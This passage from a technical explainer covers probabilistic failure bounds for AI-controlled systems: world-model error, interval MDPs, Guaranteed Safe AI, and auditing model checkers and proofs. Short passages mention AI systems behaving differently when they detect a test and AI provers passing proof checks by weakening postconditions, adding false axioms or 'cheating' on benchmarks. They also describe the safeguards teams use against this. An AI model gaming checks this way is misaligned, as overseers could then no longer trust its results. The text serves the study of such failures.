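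A proof in aHL can use this result by excluding every image outside the verified regions when the image is sampled. This adds the probability of such an image to the failure bound, and that probability again has to come from data. For photographs it is usually close to 1, because a new photograph almost never differs from a stored one by only tiny changes in its pixels. Describing a more useful region, such as "all images of an obstacle in fog", requires a mathematical model of the camera and the fog. Watson and colleagues say they use confusion matrices partly because realistic sensors are hard to model and because network verification generally works only for networks of modest size.

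Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking each new image while the system runs and rejecting it if small changes to the image would change its label. A stable label can still be wrong, so the error rate among accepted images also needs measuring. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) tracks a probability distribution over the inputs, rather than a region of inputs, through the network. Any failure probability calculated this way is an average over that distribution.

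Network verification works better when a network has few inputs. The car in Geng and colleagues' hill example has two networks. One is a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons that takes only position and speed as input. The reachability analysis includes this controller directly, with no error rate. Geng and colleagues rely on conformal prediction for the other network, which takes camera images of 400 × 600 pixels as input.

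## Entering a world model's error

A network's error rates describe how accurately a system perceives its environment. A *world model* predicts how that environment responds to the system's actions, for example where a car will be a tenth of a second after it brakes. Engineers derive such models from physical laws or train them on recorded data. A verifier can then prove that a controller rarely fails inside the model, but the proof guarantees nothing about the real world without a bound on the model's error.

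### Two programs that differ in one step

We can treat the model and the world as two programs that differ in a single line:

```
state := start
repeat T times:
    action := controller(state)
    state  := model_step(state, action)    # in the real program: world_step(state, action)
```

Suppose that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the two possible distributions of the next state is at most d. To compare whole runs, couple the two programs and let D(t) be the probability that their states have differed at any point in the first t steps. Both start in the same state, so D(0) = 0. As long as they have agreed, the controller takes the same action in both, and some coupling makes their next states differ with probability at most d. By the union bound,

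```
D(t + 1) ≤ D(t) + d,    so by induction    D(T) ≤ T × d.
```

If the runs never differ, either both fail or neither does. The real failure probability is therefore at most the model's failure probability plus Td.

Suppose a controller fails in the model with probability 0.0001 over 100 steps. If d is 0.000001, the gap adds 0.0001 and the total is 0.0002. If d is 0.001, the gap adds 0.1 and the total is 0.1001. Even a controller that never failed in the model would then have a total of 0.1, so all further work should go into the model.

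Multiplying the probabilities of agreement gives a slightly lower bound, 1 − (1 − d)^T instead of Td. For d = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is 0.0952 instead of 0.1. Some systems reach this bound. For example, a parked robot might stay in place forever in the model, while the real one rolls down a ramp with probability d in each step.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, has a similar result called the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to bound how far a controller's expected total reward in a model can be from its true value. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps. If the model gets the rewards right, the error is at most

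γd / (1 − γ)².

The square appears because a wrong transition can eliminate all the rewards that would have followed it. A failure counts only once per run, so the failure bound grows only in proportion to T.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the original proof lets the model go wrong again in runs that have already gone wrong. They track the probability on which the model and the world still agree, which shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − d per step, and arrive at

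1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

With γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. For d = 0.01, the original lemma bounds the error at 99, which makes the model's prediction almost useless, while the new bound is about 50. Lobel and Parr prove that the new bound is tight. For small d the two bounds are nearly equal, so the improvement matters most for models that are already too inaccurate for a safety case.

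### When the gap grows more slowly

The term Td is based on the assumptions that the model is equally inaccurate everywhere and that every wrong prediction leads to failure. These assumptions are often too pessimistic for real systems.

*Errors in states the controller rarely reaches.* Let d(s, a) be the distance for state s and action a. The runs can separate in state s only if they arrived there together, so D(T) is at most the sum, over all steps, of the average of d(s, a) in the model's runs. Suppose the model is exact on dry ground but has d = 0.1 on ice, and a run in the model includes 0.0002 icy steps on average. The error on ice then adds 0.00002 to the bound, whereas applying d = 0.1 to all 100 steps would give a useless bound of 10. If the model underestimates how often the robot slides onto ice, the sum includes that as an error in the preceding step. A guarantee on the average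 error is enough here, provided the average is over the states that this controller visits.

The gap adds less to the failure bound when the robot can recover from wrong predictions. Suppose a wrong prediction never causes a failure directly and only puts the robot off its predicted course. Suppose also that, in each step off course, the robot fails with probability at most 0.01 and returns to the predicted course with probability at least 0.1. It is then off course for at most ten steps on average, so each wrong prediction leads to failure with probability at most 0.1. With d = 0.001 and 100 steps, the gap adds 0.01 instead of 0.1. This argument doesn't apply to a robot beside a cliff, where one wrong prediction may be enough to make it fall.

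*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) covers systems that never leave a target region once they enter it. It uses data to show that, from every state, each step makes enough progress towards the region with probability at least 1 − ε. If K such steps are enough to reach the region, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. The bound depends on the distance to the region, not on how long the system runs.

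Suppose each real step is multiplicatively close to the model's step, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0. If the model's failure probability over 100 steps is 0.0001, the real one is at most e^0.1 × 0.0001, or about 0.00011. The additive bound would be about 0.1, because the total variation distance per step could be almost 0.001. But δ must be at least the probability of any real event that the model treats as impossible. Suppose a tyre bursts with probability 0.00001 per step, and a learned simulator gives this event probability zero because its training data contain no burst tyres. Over 100 steps this adds 0.001 to the bound, ten times the failure probability in the model.

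### Learning an interval model from data

Engineers can build the gap into an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a confidence interval from recorded data, instead of adding an allowance at the end. This usually gives a lower total than Td because it accounts for where each wrong prediction leads. For the stopping robot with the camera that mislabels 13% of foggy scenes, the worst case in an interval MDP was 0.005006, compared with 0.007412 when we added the total variation distance.

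Interval MDPs also work for systems with continuous states. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) represents such a system by a finite interval MDP, which PRISM and Storm can solve.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. An action never tried in a given state gets the interval from 0 to 1. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) reduces this problem by using unknown quantities that many transitions share. One example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The rover's position determines how much each channel contributes, but the channels' reliabilities, θ1 and θ2, are the same everywhere.

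Suppose a command gets through with probability θ1 at one position, (θ1 + θ2)/2 at another, and θ2 at a third that the rover has never visited. If the data put the first probability between 0.88 and 0.92 and the second between 0.83 and 0.87, then θ2 must lie between 2 × 0.83 − 0.92 = 0.74 and 2 × 0.87 − 0.88 = 0.86. If each position's probability were estimated separately, the third could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

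Sometimes no values of the parameters fit all the intervals. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most α, the allowed chance of error, so it is evidence that the formulas are wrong. Separate intervals can't reveal this kind of mistake.

Schnitzer and colleagues built the method into PRISM and tested it with 100,000 simulated runs per model at 99.9% confidence. Their largest model has about 1.75 million states and 9.6 million transitions, but only 1,543 different formulas in six unknowns. They report substantially tighter bounds than a standard method that pools data only between transitions with identical formulas. Finding the best controller for the exact set of possible models is NP-hard in general, so they use slightly larger sets that are easier to search. The benchmarks follow their formulas by construction, but someone has to justify the formulas for a real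 rover.

### Why a small per-step error is hard to prove

The bound d has to hold for every state and action that the controller may produce. Suppose a small world has 1,000 states and 10 actions and, in the best case, the model predicts one certain outcome each time and is never wrong. To support d = 0.000001 for all 10,000 state-action pairs with 95% joint confidence, a team needs ln(10,000/0.05) / 0.000001, or about 12 million, observations of each pair, which is 122 billion steps in total.

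Testing the finished controller directly takes far fewer steps. About 15,000 runs of 100 steps each (1.5 million steps in total) without a failure support a failure probability of at most 0.0002 at 95% confidence. For a single controller in a fixed environment, a world model learned state by state is therefore a poor way to reduce testing. A world model makes more sense if its accuracy comes from physical laws or shared parameters, or if many controllers will use it.

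The size of d also depends on what the state includes. If worn brakes affect how the car moves but the model leaves out brake wear, d has to cover every degree of wear that may occur. If a simulator predicts an exact position and the real position is always a micrometre off, the total variation distance is 1, even though the prediction is excellent for any practical purpose. To avoid this, the model has to predict a range of positions, or the proof has to measure closeness by physical distance.

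Optimising a controller against a model also tends to steer it towards the model's errors. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 routes. On 999 of them it fails with probability 0.01, as the model predicts. The last route has a staircase that is missing from the model, so the model predicts a failure probability of 0.001, but the robot always falls. A robot that picks a route at random fails about 1.1% of the time, while one that minimises predicted failure always takes the staircase route and falls.

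A bound that holds for every state and action limits this damage. The model's estimate of the failure probability is then off by at most Td, both for the controller that looks best in the model and for the one that is truly best. The failure probability of the controller that looks best is therefore at most 2Td above the lowest possible one. Lobel and Parr give the same argument for rewards.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

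Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using world models to obtain safety guarantees for advanced AI systems. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in such systems, partly because conditions change after deployment and partly because a system might behave differently when it detects a test. Their framework has three parts:

- The *world model* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
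- The *safety specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a controller in a given world model, for example the probability that it harms nobody.
- The *verifier* computes or bounds this number.

A system qualifies if the verifier's result lies within a range that society accepts. An interval MDP, a limit on the probability of a collision and PRISM together form a small example. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then check all of them, as it does when an opponent chooses the weather the robot faces.

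They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof that people can read and check. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and a sound upper bound on the failure probability is level 9. They rank world models on a separate scale, where a trained black-box simulator is level 1, a model that experts have fully audited is level 3, and one proven to soundly simplify the laws of physics is level 4.

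Dalrymple and colleagues bound the effect of model error in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. This is the bound derived above, applied to a controller that never fails in the model. They take ε as given and discuss ways to build accurate models, such as having language models write them as probabilistic programs, but how to quantify ε for a complex environment remains open.

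They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, keeping a backup controller ready and verifying behaviour only over short periods. Short periods don't lower the total on their own, since 50 periods of two steps still add up to 100d. They help if each new check starts from fresh observations and the backup can correct earlier errors, because those errors then stop affecting the system.

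### What the critics reply

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework merely moves the problem, since developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time analysing specific threats.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) notes that engineers verified that software bugs wouldn't make the Perseverance rover's Mars lander fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%. Biology is even harder to model, as a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the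 life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. One commenter objects that the original proposal includes much narrower goals, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

Dickson also describes supporters of the approach as hoping to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers several other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is *sound*, meaning that what happens is always among the possibilities it allows. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value.

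If a model is sound, there is no need to add Td, but someone still has to establish that it is sound. A model that allows enough possibilities to be sound may also allow too many for us to prove anything useful. Allowing any failure rate for the backup sensor raised the robot's total from 0.004412 to about 0.021, which may still be acceptable. As another commenter points out, it is much less clear what a useful sound model of human psychology would look like.

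Ammann's example of a good simplified model is the simulator in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. She acknowledges that this model has no certified error bound, and suggests that a monitor could detect deviations from the model and switch to a backup controller. The monitor would catch large or frequent errors, but with d = 0.001, a 100-step run may have a 90% chance of showing no deviation.

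### What existed by late 2026

Dalrymple launched a programme to develop this approach at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in funding for the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems under quantitative guarantees, and to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

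In late 2025, rapid progress in AI led the programme to cancel a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that the abilities needed now seemed likely to appear in general AI models anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

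Specifications in ARIA's programme can still be probabilistic, for example an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But the first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA says this is urgent, partly explaining its choice, because AI is also getting better at cyberattacks. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

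Software probably also has a smaller gap between model and world than most physical systems, because a processor is built to follow a written specification. But the gap isn't zero. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion. One team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains and is working with industrial partners. As of December 2026, neither the thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports a physical system with a proven numerical bound on its world model's error.

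## Auditing a finished total

Suppose the supplier of the stopping robot claims a failure probability "below 0.001 per mission" and provides a computer-checked proof. The claim is false, because the robot fails with probability 0.004412 at a single obstacle. An auditor who doesn't know that figure can still find the mistake. It makes sense to check what the proof covers before examining the tool, since even a flawless proof is useless if it bounds the wrong probability.

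### What the proof covers

The auditor first compares the postcondition with the written requirement. The robot's postcondition is "stopped = yes", but a robot that hits the obstacle and comes to rest against it also satisfies this. If the requirement is "no collision", the program also needs a variable for the stopping distance. A good test is to write a program that plainly violates the requirement and see whether it meets the postcondition. The auditor also checks that some realistic state satisfies the precondition, because otherwise the bound is true but never applies.

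The auditor next checks the time horizon. The figure of 0.004412 is for one obstacle, and the union bound for 100 obstacles is 0.441. If a total stays the same when the auditor doubles the length of the mission, it may cover only one round of a loop. In PRISM, the query `F failed` has no time limit, while `F<=100 failed` covers only the first 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

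A proof of *partial correctness* covers only runs that finish, while a proof of *total correctness* also shows that the program finishes. In aHL and ordinary Eris, endless runs don't count as failures. Suppose the robot's controller freezes in 80% of runs before it reads the camera, and the robot drives on into the obstacle. The total then falls to 0.2 × 0.004412 = 0.00088, which satisfies the supplier's claim even though the robot crashes in at least 80% of runs. To check whether a logic ignores endless runs, the auditor can replace the whole program with an endless loop and see whether the rules give it a failure bound of 0.

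A model checker can avoid this problem by computing the probability of success, which is then subtracted from 1. For the original robot, the query `P=? [ F step=3 & !failed ]` gives 0.995588, so the failure probability is still 0.004412. For the robot that freezes, the failure probability is 0.801. Even total correctness sets no deadline, so if braking must begin within half a second, the requirement has to include that limit.

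The fourth check is for unproved assumptions. In Rocq, the command `Print Assumptions` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including any proof left unfinished with `Admitted`. In EasyCrypt, the auditor can search for `admit`, and in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for `assume`. An axiom that the brake never fails and the camera never errs in fog would lower the robot's total to 0.00045. The same false assumption could also be written into the program as a probability of 0 in a random draw, which no command would list. The auditor therefore has to check, for each component, where the figure comes from and at what confidence level.

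Finally, every figure needs a unit. The brake fails with probability 0.002 each time the robot brakes. If someone mistakes this for an hourly figure and divides it by 30 brakings an hour, the robot's total drops to about 0.0025. Writing "per braking", "per run" or "per hour" beside each number usually exposes such mistakes. It also helps to note which figures hold from every state and which are averages.

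### When a model checker stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below, and model checkers commonly stop it when a round changes the values by less than some threshold. The values can still be far below the true probabilities at that point, because a small change in one round does not bound the remaining error.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It is an MDP whose highest probability of reaching a target state is 0.5. If we treat the target as failure, value iteration proceeds as follows:

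```
round    value at start    largest change in any state    distance from 0.5
  1           0.10                    0.40                      0.40
  2           0.18                    0.40                      0.32
  3           0.40                    0.22                      0.10
  4           0.42                    0.02                      0.08
```

With a threshold of 0.05, the checker stops after round 4 and reports 0.42. From here on, the best choice at the start reaches failure with probability 0.1 and stays there with probability 0.8, so each round closes only a fifth of the remaining gap.

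Results are worse for systems that take longer to finish. Suppose that in each second a robot crashes with probability 0.0000005, parks safely with the same probability and otherwise keeps driving. It eventually crashes with probability 0.5. A checker that stops once the value changes by less than 0.000001 would stop after the first round and report 0.0000005, which is one millionth of the correct figure.

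This error occurs in real tools at their usual settings. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP with a true probability of 0.75, and both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 0.000001. According to the PRISM manual page *Solution methods and options*, ordinary value iteration is still the default for MDPs, with a threshold of 0.000001 on the relative change. An auditor therefore needs to know the settings as well as the result. The stopping robot's model avoids this error because its only loops are at its final states, so three rounds give the exact total.

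Several methods give a guaranteed upper bound:

- *Interval iteration* runs a second calculation that starts at 1 and works downwards, and stops when the two nearly meet. It solved Quatmann and Katoen's example correctly in both tools, but took about 300,000 rounds. The checker must first simplify any part of the model where a run can stay forever, because values there might never come down from 1.
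- *Sound value iteration* tracks the probability that a run is still undecided and bounds how much of it can end in failure. If the state above always makes its best choice, the first round already gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. With several states, the method uses the lowest and highest such ratios as bounds.
- *Optimistic value iteration* guesses an upper bound and tests it. In the example, the first guess is 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.47. Another round raises it to 0.476, so the checker rejects it. A later guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, which confirms that it is an upper bound.

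*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, compares the main methods experimentally and recommends ordinary or optimistic value iteration as a sensible default. Of the two, only optimistic value iteration is suitable for an audit.

Computing the probability of success helps here too. If value iteration stops early, it underestimates this probability, so subtracting the result from 1 overestimates the probability of failure. The overestimate may be too high to be useful, but apart from rounding errors it is a valid upper bound.

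### Rounding errors

Even a sound method can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested a model with a true probability of 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸ against the requirement "at most 1/2". PRISM and Storm both wrongly accepted the model by default, and Storm did so even when set to use a sound method. With interval iteration, PRISM gave the right answer at a threshold of 10⁻¹¹ but the wrong one at the tighter threshold of 10⁻¹².

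An error of 10⁻¹⁸ would hardly matter for a robot, but rounding happens at every step and the errors can build up. To deal with this, Hartmanns rounds the lower values down and the upper values up. The alternative is exact arithmetic with fractions, which gave the right answer in both PRISM and Storm. Storm's website recommends its `--exact` option for models that support it, but warns that it can be much slower.

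### Certificates that another program can check

An auditor doesn't have to trust the model checker if it also supplies a *certificate*, a short proof of its result. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple certificate for upper bounds. Like the function for the tortoise and the hare, it gives each state a number that is at least the average of the next states' numbers, but here this must hold whatever the scheduler chooses. Failed states get 1.

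For the robot, the values from the backward calculation form a valid certificate. Checking it takes a single pass through the states. The supplier couldn't produce a valid certificate with 0.001 at the start, because no valid certificate contains a number below the true failure probability.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that their separate checker is correct. Two of their methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark cases. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary run with exact arithmetic, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. Certificate production usually failed to finish within the time limit for models with more than 10 million states. The translation of the PRISM program into a list of states remains unverified, as does the code that reads the files,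 so a certificate can be valid for the wrong model. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to combinations of requirements about endless runs.

Another option is to verify the algorithm itself. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves interval iteration correct in Isabelle, from the mathematics down to low-level code that includes the rounding. The verified code is about as fast as current tools. The paper also reports an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration. The omission affects only one of 78 benchmark models, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

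### What a proof assistant leaves to trust

Program logics don't have a stopping threshold, but they depend on other software. Eris depends on relatively little because its rules have machine-checked proofs in Rocq, where a small *kernel* checks every inference. Kohlen and colleagues explain that in Isabelle, which has the same design, a bug in the proof-writing tools outside the kernel does no harm because the kernel rejects any flawed proof those tools produce. The auditor still has to trust the kernel and the formal definition of Eris's programming language. If the robot runs C code, someone also has to show that this code behaves like the program in the proof.

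EasyCrypt requires more trust. According to *Formalization of security*, its program logics are built in and it contains no formal definition of how programs behave, so users can't state or prove within EasyCrypt that one of its rules is correct. The faulty rule for Laplace noise mentioned earlier shows that this is a real risk. EasyCrypt's predecessor, CertiCrypt, did include a formal definition of its programming language.

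| Method | What the auditor has to trust, besides the model and the requirement |
|---|---|
| Model checker without a certificate | the whole tool, including its stopping rule and rounding |
| Model checker with a certificate | the translation from model text to states, and the certificate checker |
| Eris | Rocq's kernel and the definition of the programming language |
| EasyCrypt | its built-in rules and the automatic solvers it calls |
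| Caesar | its translation of programs into formulas, and the solver Z3 |

### Proofs written by AI

Writing machine-checked proofs used to take experts weeks or months, but AI systems now do much of it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models received specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean. On a set of Hoare triples in Lean, all the models together solved 7.6%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model's success rate on DafnyBench, where models fill in missing proof hints, rose from about 68% in the original study to 89%.

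The results closest to failure bounds come from EasyCrypt. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proves theorems about cryptographic programs. A single agent proved the harder kinds of lemma in 67% of runs, and several agents exploring different routes did so in 90%. Given only the specification and the main theorem, the system completed a proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used encryption scheme, in about 5 hours for about $420. Ma and colleagues estimate that the original proof took experts several person-months.

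In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent all 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, the Rocq framework on which Eris is built. The agent proved every one without expert help. Earlier AI provers had solved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in other collections. Iris's proofs have long been public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but that doesn't make the new proofs any less valid.

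A proof checker examines every step and rejects invalid ones unless it has a bug, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an AI system wrote the proof. But it can't check whether the specification and axioms are correct, because it has nothing to compare them with. An AI system asked to prove the supplier's bound of 0.001 can't find a valid proof from true assumptions, but it could still produce a file that passes the check by weakening the postcondition or adding a false axiom.

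Both teams guard against this. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, people supplied the specification, the system could not change that specification or the final theorem, and no `admit` could remain. Kan and colleagues' software rejects `Admitted`, axioms that assume the goal, and files in which a target lemma is missing or altered. Such safeguards matter. *DafnyPro* (2026), whose own system scores above 85% on DafnyBench, attributes some overestimated scores in earlier work to "cheating".

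Locking the specification helps only if it was already correct. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow in which language models develop the specification as well as the program and the proof. If a model misunderstands the requirement, the same mistake can end up in both the program and its specification, and the proof will still succeed. Someone has to compare the final theorem with the original requirement, preferably without relying on the model's explanation of it.

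### Audit list

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes count as failures? | A robot that has crashed still satisfies the postcondition. |
| Which starting states does the bound cover? | A mission can begin outside the precondition. |
| How long is a mission? | The total stays the same for a mission twice as long. |
| Do frozen runs count as failures? | An endless loop gets a failure bound of 0. |
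| What does the proof assume? | A component has no figure, or the file contains `Admitted`, `admit` or `assume`. |
| What is the unit of each figure? | The calculation mixes figures per braking and per hour. |
| Does each figure hold from every state? | A test average appears as an aHL index. |
| Why may the proof multiply probabilities? | Nobody has looked for shared causes of failure. |
| How certain are the measured figures? | The total has no joint confidence level. |
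| How did the model checker decide to stop? | It used ordinary value iteration from below. |
| Can another program confirm the result? | There is no certificate and no run with exact arithmetic. |
| Who checked the specification and axioms? | Only the AI system that wrote them did. |
| Does the proof match the installed system? | The supplier has since changed the code, the sensors or the neural network. |
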